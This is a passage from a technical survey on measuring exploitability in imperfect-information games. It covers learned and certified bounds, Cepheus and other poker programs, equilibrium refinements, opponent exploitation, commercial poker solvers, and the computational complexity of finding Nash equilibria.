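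The learned method can also fail completely. Timbers and colleagues tried it on chess programs they had trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play method for games without hidden information. It learned to beat a version saved after 50,000 training steps but not versions saved after 100,000 or more. They think the learner never won a game against the stronger versions, so its results contained no information about which moves were better. A score near zero may therefore mean that the strategy is strong or that the learner never began to improve.

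In Go, the method consistently beat a strong program by exploiting how the game ended. Computer rules score every stone left on the board, whereas human players would first remove those certain to be captured. The learned opponent prolonged the game until the program, which had evaluated its position as won, passed too early and lost on the count. The weakness was real under the rules used, but it is little evidence of how well the program plays in general.

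Computing time and memory limit the method further. A run in chess or Go used 68 of Google's specialised processors for a day. In Leduc hold'em, the learned response took 150 seconds, while an exact one takes 30 millionths of a second, so the method makes sense only where exact calculation is impossible. It also requires holding the opponent's full range in memory, which is possible in hold'em but not in Stratego, with its 10³³ arrangements.

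The amount of training an opponent needs to beat a strategy gives some information that an exact exploitability figure lacks. For example, a chess program that loses only to one obscure line and one that always resigns are both fully exploitable, but an opponent would need more training to beat the first.

### Certificates

A lower bound on a strategy's exploitability can't show that the strategy is good. That requires an upper bound. Zhang and Sandholm show in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* that exploring part of the game can be enough to prove one. Their *certificate* consists of a pair of strategies and the explored part of the game tree. Wherever exploration stopped, the certificate records only a lower and an upper limit on what the first player could still receive.

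The bound follows from two calculations. First, assume the lower limit at every unexplored point and compute the least that the first player's strategy x can earn against any opponent. Call this L(x). The true worst case can only be better. Second, assume the upper limits and compute the most that any first player can earn against the second player's strategy y. Call this H(y). The true best response can only do worse. Therefore

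NashConv ≤ H(y) − L(x)

whatever the unexplored parts contain. Checking the bound takes time proportional to the explored part alone. The result limits the *sum* of the two players' losses, so a reader has to halve it before comparing it with an average.

In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, the first player never opens with a bet. Two of the game's thirty endings have the first player bet and the second call with the jack. Both players would have to depart from their strategies to reach these endings. A test for equilibrium lets only one player depart at a time, so the endings never enter the calculation, and their payoffs could be anything. The same is true of the two endings in which the first player bets and the second folds the king, and of the two in which the second player bets the queen after a pass and the first calls with the jack or folds the king. A certificate with no error can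 therefore leave out six of the thirty endings.

To find a certificate, Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm starts with only the first position. It solves the explored part of the game twice, once with the lower limits and once with the upper limits, then expands the unexplored points that the players would reach if each used its more optimistic solution. It repeats these steps, and when no such points remain, the error is zero. A user who accepts some error can stop earlier.

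| Game | Positions in the game | Explored for an exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, nothing hidden | 2.0 million | 1.1% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 2.0 million | 13.3% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards, prizes in random order | 8.5 million | 21.7% |
| Leduc hold'em, 13 ranks | 3.6 million with at most 12 raises in a row | 9.4% |

The Leduc game in this test allows unlimited raises, so its tree is infinite. The algorithm proved an exact solution of the infinite game without expanding any position with more than twelve consecutive raises.

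Small certificates do not always exist. Zhang and Sandholm describe a game of many rounds in which each player chooses heads or tails, and after each round only one of them learns what the other chose. In this game, any certificate with a small error must contain nearly the whole game tree. They also proved that finding the smallest certificate, even approximately, is computationally hard. Apart from the Leduc games, the largest game in their tests had 8.5 million positions, far fewer than hold'em.

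Big pots make the problem worse. In no-limit hold'em with 200 big blinds, an unexplored branch may have to count as a possible loss of the whole stack. If chance and the tested strategy let an opponent reach such a branch in one hand out of a thousand, it could add about 200 mbb/g to the upper bound. No useful certificate is known for the large poker and Stratego programs, so at best there is a lower bound on their exploitability.

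### Telling which kind of figure a paper reports

The method used to find the opponent settles what a number means:

| How the opponent arose | What the figure is |
|---|---|
| A full walk through the game, or a sequence-form calculation | exact, apart from rounding |
| The same calculation inside an abstraction or with restricted bets | exact for the smaller game only |
| Local best response, or a trained opponent | lower bound |
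| A certificate with limits on the unexplored parts | upper bound |
| Other programs or people in a match | a match result, and at most a weak lower bound |

If a paper is vague about how it measured exploitability, the size of the game narrows the possibilities. The largest exact calculations so far are for limit hold'em, so an "exact" exploitability for no-limit hold'em with deep stacks must refer to a reduced game, as the figure of 90 mbb/g did. An interval such as ±122 around a single strategy's figure suggests that the figure was estimated from sampled hands and is therefore a lower bound. Intervals across several training runs describe how much the strategies vary, and each strategy may still have been measured exactly. A zero or negative result from LBR means that the test found no way to exploit the strategy.

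Papers often combine several kinds of measurement. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports exact exploitability, averaged over players, for Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and liar's dice, and ranks programs by matches in more than 400 other test environments. The system evolved a component that guesses which cards an opponent holds from how that opponent has played. Adding this component raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc and from 0.47 to 0.57 in liar's dice, because a worst-case opponent can choose actions that make the guess wrong.

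If the code is available, the easiest way to check how it combines the results for the two seats is to run it on the two Kuhn poker strategies that never bluff. It should return 1/6 if it adds the results, 1/12 if it averages them and 1/9 if it takes the maximum.

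## Reading an exploitability figure

How small an exploitability figure has to be depends on the game and on what the strategy is for. A small figure doesn't establish how well the strategy does in matches or how closely it resembles an equilibrium strategy, though readers often assume it does.

### Where the threshold of 1 mbb/g comes from

Bowling and colleagues based their threshold for an essentially solved game on what a lifetime of limit hold'em could reveal to someone who always plays the best response:

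threshold = 1.64 × 5 big blinds / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 1.05 mbb/g

Multiplying hands per hour, hours per day, days per year and years gives the number of hands played. Dividing 5 big blinds by the square root of that number gives 0.64 mbb/g, the standard error of the average result.

A normally distributed result falls 1.64 or more standard errors below its mean 5 per cent of the time, so an opponent whose true advantage is 1.05 mbb/g would have a 5 per cent chance of still being behind after 70 years of play. At Cepheus's actual exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g, the chance is about 6 per cent.

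The threshold depends on several assumptions. The standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand comes from earlier play, and a best response might produce larger or smaller swings. The calculation also assumes a single player, but a hundred players who pooled their results could detect an advantage ten times smaller. A player who used AIVAT, the luck-correcting technique described earlier, would need about 44 times fewer hands, lowering the threshold to roughly 0.16 mbb/g. An opponent whose advantage equals the threshold would get a statistically significant result only half the time, and would need twice that advantage to get one 95 per cent of the time.

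The best-response calculation is exact, so none of this affects how accurately the error is known. The threshold is only a convention for deciding when the remaining error no longer matters to a human player.

Other games need their own calculation. In the no-limit hold'em tests with local best response, the widest confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 25 big blinds per hand, which gives a threshold of about 5 mbb/g over a lifetime of play. For a board game that lasts half an hour and pays 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a lifetime is about 613,000 games. The standard deviation is at most 1, so the threshold is about 0.002 points per game. A paper that applies "under 1 mbb/g" to a different game without this calculation has not shown that the game is essentially solved in Bowling and colleagues' sense.

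### When exploitability and match results disagree

After solving limit hold'em, Bowling and colleagues tested older programs spanning a decade against Cepheus. They ran each deal twice with the seats swapped, which removes much of the luck, and most programs played two million hands. The table compares what each program lost to Cepheus with what it would have lost to a best response, in mbb/g.

| Program | Year | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
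|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 2003 | not computed | 74.9 ± 23.7 |
| Hyperborean | 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris | 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean | 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris | 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean | 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean | 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean | 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
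| Cepheus | 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

(The figures for the 2011 program and for CFR-BR differ by a few mbb/g from those that Johanson and colleagues published in 2012.)

The two columns mostly improve together, but Hyperborean 2009 is an exception. It was the most exploitable program for which anyone computed a figure, yet it lost less to Cepheus than any program before it. Its designers used *strategy grafting*, which solves the abstract game in separate fragments and then joins the results. This allowed a much finer abstraction, which improved the program's play in matches. But solving the fragments separately gives no guarantee about how exploitable the joined strategy is, and a perfect opponent could have won far more from the 2009 program than from the 2008 version.

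CFR-BR and Hyperborean 2011 used the same abstraction. CFR-BR's exploitability was about a third of Hyperborean's, but their losses to Cepheus differed by less than the margin of error.

The columns can differ this much because a best response exploits every weakness in its opponent, while Cepheus plays the same way against everyone. Cepheus won only about 4 per cent of what a best response would win against Hyperborean 2009, 25 per cent against CFR-BR, and between 7 and 10 per cent against the others. If the standard deviation is 5 big blinds per hand, a best response would typically need about 350 hands to show a significant profit against Hyperborean 2009, and Cepheus would need about 190,000.

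Match results are also noisy. Bowling and colleagues calculate that an ordinary match of 100,000 hands has a 95 per cent interval of ±31 mbb/g, which is wider than Cepheus's advantage over every program in the table except PsOpti4. Narrowing that interval to ±1 mbb/g would take about 96 million hands.

Exploitability is the better measure when an opponent may be able to study the strategy, for example when a program is public and never changes. Li and colleagues point out that tests against a fixed set of opponents can reward a program for exploiting those opponents' peculiarities, even if doing so leaves it open to being exploited in turn.

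The argument for judging strategies by match results is that nobody plays perfectly. People may never exploit a weakness that takes a supercomputer to find, and CFR-BR's strategies lost to more exploitable ones from the same abstraction. In games too large for a best-response calculation, matches are often the only evidence of a strategy's strength.

Matches against people need careful analysis, though. Visitors to a website played more than 3.5 million hands against Cepheus, which won 169.9 ± 5.2 mbb/g from them. Most visitors never finished a match of 100 hands, so the result is little evidence of how Cepheus would do against strong players. Selecting the players with the best results would not have solved this, because many of them would just have been lucky.

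Bowling and colleagues instead took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands and split each one's hands in half. They used the first half to sort the players into five tiers and the second to measure Cepheus's winnings. Cepheus won 225 mbb/g from the bottom tier and 87 from the top. Even the top tier lost to Cepheus at a higher rate than any program in the table did, including the highly exploitable Hyperborean 2009.

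### Low exploitability does not mean similar play

Exploitability measures payoffs, and two strategies can be close in payoff but play very differently. Some papers nevertheless describe it as a distance. *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (2026), for example, intuitively calls it the "strategic distance" between a strategy profile and an equilibrium.

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins the stake if the choices match, and the other wins it if they differ. The only equilibrium strategy is to choose each side half the time. A player who chooses heads with probability p can lose at most s × |2p − 1| per game on average, where s is the stake. With a stake of 0.001, a player who always chooses heads has an exploitability of only 0.001, even though that strategy is as far from equilibrium as possible. Raising the stake to 1 makes the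 same strategy a thousand times more exploitable.

The reverse inference does hold, because closeness to an equilibrium strategy limits exploitability. Let d be the amount of probability one would have to move to turn a player's strategy into an equilibrium strategy, and let Δ be the range of possible payoffs. The player's average payoff against any opponent is at most d × Δ lower than with the equilibrium strategy, so exploitability is at most d × Δ. Always choosing heads in matching pennies has d = 0.5 and Δ = 2s, so the limit is s, which is exactly that strategy's exploitability. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2026) proves a bound of the same form for congestion games, in which players choose shared resources, such as roads, that become less rewarding as more players use them.

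Strategies close to equilibrium are hard to exploit, but so are some that are far from it. In poker, this happens most easily with decisions where the pot is small or two actions earn almost the same. A solver can stop with the wrong frequencies for many of these decisions even though the measured exploitability is tiny.

Distance in strategy has its own problems, because it can jump when the opponent's strategy barely changes. *Nash without Numbers* (2026), which studies games where players can only rank outcomes, without payoffs to compare, measures how far each player's strategy is from the nearest best response. In matching pennies, a player who wants to match and always chooses heads is at distance 0 if the opponent chooses heads 50.1 per cent of the time. If the opponent chooses heads 49.9 per cent of the time, the best response is always tails and the distance is as large as possible,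 yet the player does worse than the best response by only 0.4 per cent of the stake. The paper smooths the best responses to remove the jumps.

Even an exact solution may not be the only optimal way to play, because some games, such as Kuhn poker, have several equilibria. In a two-player zero-sum game, any mixture of two optimal strategies is also optimal, so a player has either one optimal strategy or infinitely many.

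Cepheus almost never opens with a call as the dealer, and it rarely makes the last allowed raise in the first round, even with a pair of aces. Bowling and colleagues caution that other equilibrium strategies may differ. The fact that Cepheus rarely opens with a call is strong evidence about good play, but the run did not prove that every optimal strategy does the same. The bound on the game value, by contrast, holds for every equilibrium.

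### Mistakes in positions that good play avoids

An equilibrium strategy can also play badly in situations that would never arise if both players played well. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm) gives a small zero-sum example. The first player can end the game at once and win 1 point, or hand the move to the second player, who then chooses between winning 5 points and ending the game at 0.

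Suppose the first player can end the game at once and earn 1, or hand the move to the second player, who can take 5 or 0. If the second player plans to take 0, the first player would earn 0 by handing over the move, so ending the game is better. The second player then never has to choose, and the plan is part of an equilibrium with zero exploitability. But if the first player hands over the move by mistake, the second player gives up 5 points.

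Exploitability doesn't capture this because it measures only what an opponent can gain. For example, if a poker opponent makes a blunder worth 20 big blinds, the program can then make errors worth up to 20 big blinds in that position without raising its exploitability, because the opponent still gains nothing overall. Kroer and colleagues note that an equilibrium strategy might give back everything it won from the opponent's mistake.

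CFR has the same problem. The weight it gives an information set depends on how likely the opponent's current strategy is to reach it. Once the opponent stops taking an action, the solver stops updating its response to that action.

*Equilibrium refinements* are stricter definitions of equilibrium that rule out some of these strategies. Most use the *trembling hand*, an idea the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1975. Every player has a small chance of making a mistake, so the players occasionally reach every part of the game and have a reason to plan for it. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) defines one version, *extensive-form perfect equilibrium*, using restricted games in which every action at every decision must have a probability of at least ε. An extensive-form perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of these restricted games as ε shrinks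 to zero.

In the example, the first player now hands over the move with probability at least ε. Taking the 5 points earns the second player about 5ε more than ending the game at 0, so the second player takes them for every positive ε, and therefore also in the limit as ε goes to 0.

The refinements differ in which mistakes they take into account:

| Refinement | What a player allows for |
|---|---|
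| Extensive-form perfect | future mistakes by the opponents and by the player |
| Quasi-perfect | future mistakes by the opponents only |
| Proper | mistakes that are much rarer the more they cost |
| Perfect Bayesian | explicit beliefs about the hidden state, consistent with how everyone plays |

Suppose a player can take a prize now or wait one move and take the same prize. In an extensive-form perfect equilibrium, the player takes it now because they might make a mistake on the later move. A quasi-perfect equilibrium allows either choice.

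All of these refined equilibria are still Nash equilibria, so in a two-player zero-sum game they have zero exploitability, just like unrefined ones. A reader therefore can't tell from an exploitability figure whether a solution is refined. Kroer and colleagues instead measured the largest regret at any single information set, including those that play rarely reaches. Their method runs the excessive gap technique on a version of the game in which every action has a small fixed minimum probability. It played much better in the rarely reached parts of the game and converged about as fast as the usual methods.

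A player who keeps to the minimum probability in actual play wins less. With a minimum of 0.01 in the example above, the first player lets the opponent move one time in a hundred and wins about 0.06 points less on average. Very small minimums reduce this loss but can make the calculation numerically unstable.

Refinements are becoming easier to compute. Konicki and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, adapt CFR to minimise regret at each information set given the player's beliefs there. They prove that the method is correct for two-player zero-sum games and that it is only moderately slower than ordinary CFR. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) shows how to compute another refinement efficiently.

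Refinements matter most when a program combines solutions of different parts of a game, as in re-solving during play. The remedy of Kubíček and colleagues described earlier is a weak refinement that makes the opponent enter the re-solved part at least occasionally. In their example, it stops the solver from returning a blueprint that forfeits half the time for no reason.

### Winning more from weak opponents

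Against an equilibrium strategy, all the actions that an equilibrium opponent would mix earn the same amount. An opponent who uses those actions in the wrong proportions, such as the Kuhn poker player who never bluffs, therefore loses nothing extra. Only actions that an equilibrium opponent would avoid earn less.

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) calculates the effect in Kuhn poker for several simple playing styles. The "nit" bets and calls only with the king. The "maniac" bets every jack and king and calls with every queen. The "folder" never bets or calls. The figures are in chips per hand, averaged over both seats.

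| Opponent | Equilibrium strategy wins | Best response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nit | 0 | 0.25 |
| Maniac | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always bets when first to speak, or facing a bet | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Folder | 0.14 | 1.00 |

Equilibrium strategies all have an exploitability of zero, but they can win quite different amounts from the same weak player, such as the folder. The folder never bets, so the first player wins with the king, breaks even with the queen and wins with the jack only by bluffing. The average over both seats is 0.11 if the first player never bluffs and 0.22 if the first player bluffs with one jack in three. The paper says it used the second strategy, but 0.14 corresponds to bluffing with one jack in ten.

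*AlphaExploitem* is a neural network that adapts to its opponent by reading the record of their earlier hands. Murgoci and colleagues trained it with PPO against its own earlier versions and a set of hand-written weak players. In Leduc hold'em it won 1.10 per hand against the weak players from its training and 1.16 against others it had not trained against. (The paper uses chips and big blinds interchangeably as the unit.) An equilibrium strategy won 0.41 and 0.53 against the same two groups. When the record of earlier hands was hidden, the network's winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52, so about half of its winnings came from adapting.

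The network also nearly broke even against an equilibrium strategy, which the paper presents as evidence that it had not become weak. But the nit in Kuhn poker does too, and it loses 0.25 chips per hand to a best response. Murgoci and colleagues did not test the network against a best response to its own play, and all but one of the weak players in their evaluation played a single fixed strategy.

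*StratFormer* has a similar aim. In Leduc hold'em, its strongest result was against a player who raises far too often and whom a best response would beat by 1.26 big blinds per hand. The program won 0.839 from this player, while an equilibrium strategy won only 0.018. The researchers built the opponents from an equilibrium strategy, changing the proportions only where it mixed several actions. The equilibrium strategy won so little because it cannot exploit such changes.

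Over all twelve test opponents, *StratFormer* won 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy. It did 0.050 worse than the equilibrium strategy when both faced an equilibrium opponent. Against a player who calls slightly too often, it did 0.171 worse, apparently because it bluffed too much against someone who seldom folds. Predicting an opponent's actions was therefore not enough to choose a good reply.

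The risk in all such methods is that a strategy built to punish one weakness opens up others. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, limit the risk by computing the exploitability of each new strategy before using it. Their program works in steps:

1. It starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts how often the opponent takes each action in similar situations.
2. It treats a difference from equilibrium play as real only when a confidence interval, valid however often the program checks it, lies more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency.
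3. It builds a cautious model of the opponent from the confirmed differences, using the smallest deviation consistent with the data.
4. It solves a modified game in which the opponent follows this model with probability p and plays freely otherwise. A larger p gives a more aggressive reply.
5. It computes an exact best response to the result, and plays the new strategy only if the exploitability is within a budget that the user has set.

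If the model of the opponent is wrong, the program may win less, but its expected loss per hand cannot exceed the budget. With a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, it won an average of 0.209 chips per hand from 24 flawed opponents in Leduc hold'em. A best response computed from each opponent's actual strategy would have won 1.169. Much of the gap arose because the program could learn little in 800 hands, and it profited reliably from only 13 of the 24 opponents. The budget also limited its winnings. In a test on six opponents, doubling the budget raised them from 0.160 to 0.234.

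Against an opponent who adapted by playing a best response to the program's current strategy on every hand, the version without a budget lost 1.79 chips per hand, while the worst expected loss on any hand with the budget was 0.063. A simpler method used the same model but played the full best response to it half the time and an equilibrium strategy the other half. It won slightly more, 0.227, but at one point its strategy was exploitable for 2.04, almost fourteen times the budget.

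The program is slow to detect small errors spread over many decisions. Confirming that an opponent takes an action 28 per cent of the time instead of 10 requires about a thousand observations, and 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each type of situation. The program had begun to exploit 1 of 12 such opponents after 800 hands, and 7 after 5,000.

The method also needs an exact best response for each candidate strategy. Computing one takes 3 milliseconds in Leduc hold'em and about a day on 72 processors in limit hold'em. It is impossible in full no-limit hold'em, so a player who departs from equilibrium there has no computed limit on how much they could lose.

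Human professionals make the same trade-off by judgement. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don't Always Use It* describes a player who should fold according to the theory but has noticed that the opponent tends to bet too much with mediocre hands.

### What "0.5 per cent of the pot" means

Many poker players study with commercial solvers, which usually report their accuracy as a percentage of the pot. The solvers calculate this percentage as described in the previous section, but for a game that the user has specified.

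PioSOLVER's *UPI (Universal Poker Interface) documentation* (2015) lists the commands for setting up such a game. The user enters a weight for each of the 1,326 possible private hands for each player, the shared cards, the starting pot, and every betting sequence the program should consider. The program then builds the tree and solves it, stopping when it reaches a target accuracy that the user can set in chips or as a fraction of the pot. The default target is zero, so the solver runs until someone stops it.

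The program's results list each player's expected winnings, what each would win with the "most exploitive" strategy against the other's current one, and a figure labelled "exploitable for". The user can check from the other figures whether this last one is a sum over the two players or an average.

The percentage is relative to the pot at the start of the specified tree. In *Why is exploitability in percent and what is it in regard to?*, snickerton put this question to the makers of an open-source solver. According to the reply, the library measures exploitability in chips, and the applications built on it divide by the starting pot. PioSOLVER and GTO+, another commercial program, probably do the same, according to the reply.

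On a flop with a 6-big-blind pot, an exploitability of 0.5 per cent of the pot is 30 mbb for each hand that reaches that flop. In a 40-big-blind pot, it is 200 mbb. If only one hand in ten reaches the 6-big-blind flop, the error there changes the player's overall result by about 3 mbb/g. A percentage of the pot therefore can't be compared directly with a figure such as Cepheus's 0.986 mbb/g, which covers the whole game from the deal.

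Commercial products vary in how carefully their accuracy is described. WPT GTO Trainer advertises solutions for 1,755 flops with an exploitability between 0.1 and 0.6 per cent of the pot, and also calls them "true Nash Equilibrium solutions". Strictly, they are approximate equilibria of the games its makers set up. Poker Academy's *GTO Postflop Solver* advertises "0.6% average Nash Distance". Poker players generally use this term for exploitability, so it does not mean that the solver's frequencies are within 0.6 per cent of the equilibrium frequencies. According to the same page, the game being solved is limited to two players, up to five bet sizes and three raises, and stacks of at most 200 big blinds, with ranges taken from the betting before the flop.

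A best response inside such a tree can use only the bets the user entered. The programs do not group hands, so they avoid the error from card abstraction but not the error from restricted betting. The earlier test of a no-limit program that also left hands ungrouped suggests how large this error can be. That program was exploitable for 90 mbb/g within its own bet sizes, but local best response won 2,403 mbb/g from it using other sizes. Someone studying a particular hand can add the missing bet and solve again, but a program in the middle of a match could do this only by re-solving.

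The starting ranges matter just as much. The solver assumes that both players reach the flop with the ranges the user entered, the same assumption as in unsafe re-solving. If the real opponent plays a wider range before the flop, the solution may be accurate to 0.1 per cent, but for a situation that never occurs. Card Player's *Myths and Misconceptions About Game Theory and Poker Solvers Part Two* adds that solvers assume a small blind of exactly half the big blind, while many live games use $1–$3 or $2–$3 blinds, or a third blind. According to the article, the precise numbers that solvers report make their output look more accurate than it is.

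The percentage also applies to the tree as a whole, and rarely used branches can be much less accurate. PioSOLVER has one command that computes the exploitability of a single branch and another that solves only that branch further. Anyone studying an unusual line should use both before trusting its frequencies. The program can also lock the opponent's strategy at a chosen decision and solve the rest, which shows how to exploit a specific habit. The resulting strategy has no guarantee against an opponent who doesn't have that habit.

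Solver users can misread individual decisions in a similar way. The poker professional Galfond (2026), in *A Pile of Non-Mistakes*, describes players who skip a frightening bluff because the solver rates it as break-even. Skipping it once loses nothing against the solver's strategy, but a player who skips all such bluffs bluffs too rarely, and an observant opponent can start folding to the player's bets. The second player in Kuhn poker who never bluffs makes the same error. Galfond also warns, in *Why I'm More Exploitable Than You*, that players who come close to a solver's play can still be very exploitable. A training program that scores each decision by its loss against the solver's strategy measures the equivalent of the loss to Cepheus, and a player can score almost perfectly while being as exploitable as Hyperborean 2009.

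## Games with more than two players or payoffs that do not cancel

The guarantee that an equilibrium strategy gives in heads-up poker does not hold in games with three or more players, or in two-player games where both players can lose.

### What an equilibrium strategy stops protecting against

Suppose three players each choose heads or tails at the same time. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays 1 chip to each of the other two. The payoffs always sum to zero.

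Suppose all three players flip fair coins. A player who chooses heads faces two heads a quarter of the time and breaks even, one head and one tail half the time and wins 1, and two tails a quarter of the time and loses 2. The average is 0, and tails gives the same. No player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an exact equilibrium (ε = 0).

If two of the players always choose heads, the third, still flipping a coin, is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 chip per game on average. The other two don't need to signal during play or even to have met, since a shared habit is enough. Neither would have gained by adopting the habit alone, and ε measures only what a player can gain by changing strategy alone. No strategy in this game can guarantee more than −1 against two coordinated opponents, so the equilibrium payoff of 0 is not guaranteed.

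The game has other equilibria, including "all heads" and "all tails". If one player follows "all tails" while the other two follow "all heads", that player loses 2 chips every time. Each player's strategy is part of an equilibrium, but the combination is not an equilibrium. As noted earlier, this cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game.

Two-player games can have the same problem if the payoffs don't cancel. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road both want to keep to the same side. "Both left" and "both right" are equilibria, but a driver following one will crash into a driver following the other. When both drivers are following the same equilibrium, one who switches sides harms both, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game a change that harms one player benefits the other.

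Two runs of a solver with different random seeds can therefore each end with a tiny ε and still produce strategies that do badly together. Players could avoid this by agreeing on a rule, such as always choosing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. But finding that equilibrium is NP-hard even in two-player games, as Yannakakis (2008) explains in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

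Being zero-sum does not make a game easier to solve once there are three players. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern observed in the 1940s that any game can be made zero-sum by adding a player whose payoff offsets the total of the others. In the road example, a bystander with no decisions to make could pay the drivers whatever they earn. Three-player zero-sum games are therefore at least as hard to solve as two-player games in general.

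### Why finding any equilibrium is hard

Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. That approach does not suit the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium, because NP consists of yes-or-no questions and, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out, the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes.

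In the early 1990s Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution for the same reason as the class's standard problem, *End of a Line*. That problem concerns a huge set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out, so that the arrows form separate lines and loops. Given one end of a line, the task is to find its other end, which must exist, or an end of any other line. The input is a pair of small circuits that compute the points before and after any given point. If the points have 100-bit labels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, and following the line from its known end could take too many steps to be practical.

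The Lemke–Howson algorithm, a classic method for two-player games, finds an equilibrium by following this kind of line. In the worst case it takes exponentially many steps.

A problem is *PPAD-complete* if it belongs to the class PPAD and a fast method for it would solve every other problem in the class. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in *The complexity of computing a Nash equilibrium* (2005) that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players, and other proofs soon covered three players. As *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains, the proof builds a game in which every equilibrium carries out the circuits' calculation gate by gate, so anyone who finds an equilibrium can read off the end of a line.

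Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players whose payoffs need not cancel, as Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) showed in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*. The result also holds for approximate equilibria if ε has to shrink as a fixed power of the number of actions, for example as 1/n. Many researchers had expected two-player games to be easier because, when the payoffs are rational numbers, these games always have an equilibrium with rational probabilities, whereas some three-player games have only irrational ones.

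These results concern the worst case. Chen and colleagues cite a method that finds an equilibrium of a *random* two-player game in polynomial time. But they also proved that adding a little random noise to the payoffs of a hard game does not generally make it easy, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of PPAD quickly, so practitioners can't assume that hard games are isolated cases. Daskalakis and colleagues also take the hardness result as evidence that people playing some games would take prohibitively long to reach an equilibrium.

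### Accepting a fixed error

The results so far do not rule out methods with a fixed ε, such as 1 per cent of the payoff range. If payoffs are scaled to between 0 and 1, every pair of strategies is a 1-Nash equilibrium, so only values of ε below 1 are informative.

In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a simple method for approximating an equilibrium to within any fixed ε. If each player draws about log n/ε² samples from an equilibrium strategy over n actions and mixes evenly over the sample, the result is nearly as good as the original. Such small mixtures must therefore exist, and a program can find them by trying every combination. This takes n^O(log n/ε²) steps, which is more than any polynomial but much less than exponential. With 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, the exponent is around 690 even before any constant factor, so the method is only of theoretical interest.

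Rubinstein (*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, 2016) showed that a method substantially faster than the 2003 one is unlikely, since for some small, unspecified constant ε any method probably needs about n^(log n) steps. In September 2026, Golowich (*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*) extended this result to an ε that shrinks as the game grows, and found the 2003 method essentially optimal in that case too.

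Both results assume that End of a Line takes nearly exponential time. This assumption is modelled on the *exponential time hypothesis*, which concerns the logical problem of satisfiability. Algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that hypothesis in October 2026. They reduce the exponent only slightly, from n to roughly n/√(log n), as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) describe in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. The assumption about End of a Line already allows for savings of this size, so the new algorithms do not directly contradict it, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*.

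The assumption has still lost some of its support. Rubinstein defended it partly by noting that researchers widely relied on the original hypothesis. He also cited a proof that any method that can only query the circuits, without looking inside them, needs that long, and this argument still holds. PPAD-completeness doesn't depend on either hypothesis.

Polynomial-time methods exist for larger errors. For two players, the best guaranteed error was about 0.339 from 2008 until 2023, when it fell to 1/3. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, October 2026) lowered it to about 0.3095. For three players, the best is 1/2. A general construction turns a guarantee of α for k players into one of 1/(2 − α) for k + 1 players, which gives 2/3 for four players and 3/4 for five.

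These guarantees are far too weak for a game like poker. In heads-up limit hold'em a player can win or lose up to 24 big blinds per hand, a range of 48, so an error of 0.31 of the payoff range is about 15 big blinds per hand. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 on average.

Deng and colleagues proved that the guarantees must worsen as the number of players grows. Under the same assumption about End of a Line, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a fixed ε below 1 for every number of players. This holds even if a fixed share of the players, say half, may gain more than ε by deviating.

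### Getting near an equilibrium

As the earlier example of matching pennies with a tiny stake showed, strategies with a small ε need not be close to an equilibrium. For two-player games, however, Etessami and Yannakakis (2010) proved in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* that for any desired distance there is an ε, which can be written with a reasonable number of digits, such that every ε-equilibrium lies within that distance of an exact equilibrium.

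Some three-player games have a single equilibrium, yet an ε-equilibrium can be almost as far from it as possible even when ε is doubly exponentially small. An intuitive reason is that a player's payoff in a three-player game depends on the product of the other two players' probabilities, so a game can force one probability to equal the square of another. Starting from 1/2 and squaring ten times gives about 10⁻³⁰⁸. A difference of that size in one player's payoff can determine whether another player should choose an action almost always or almost never.

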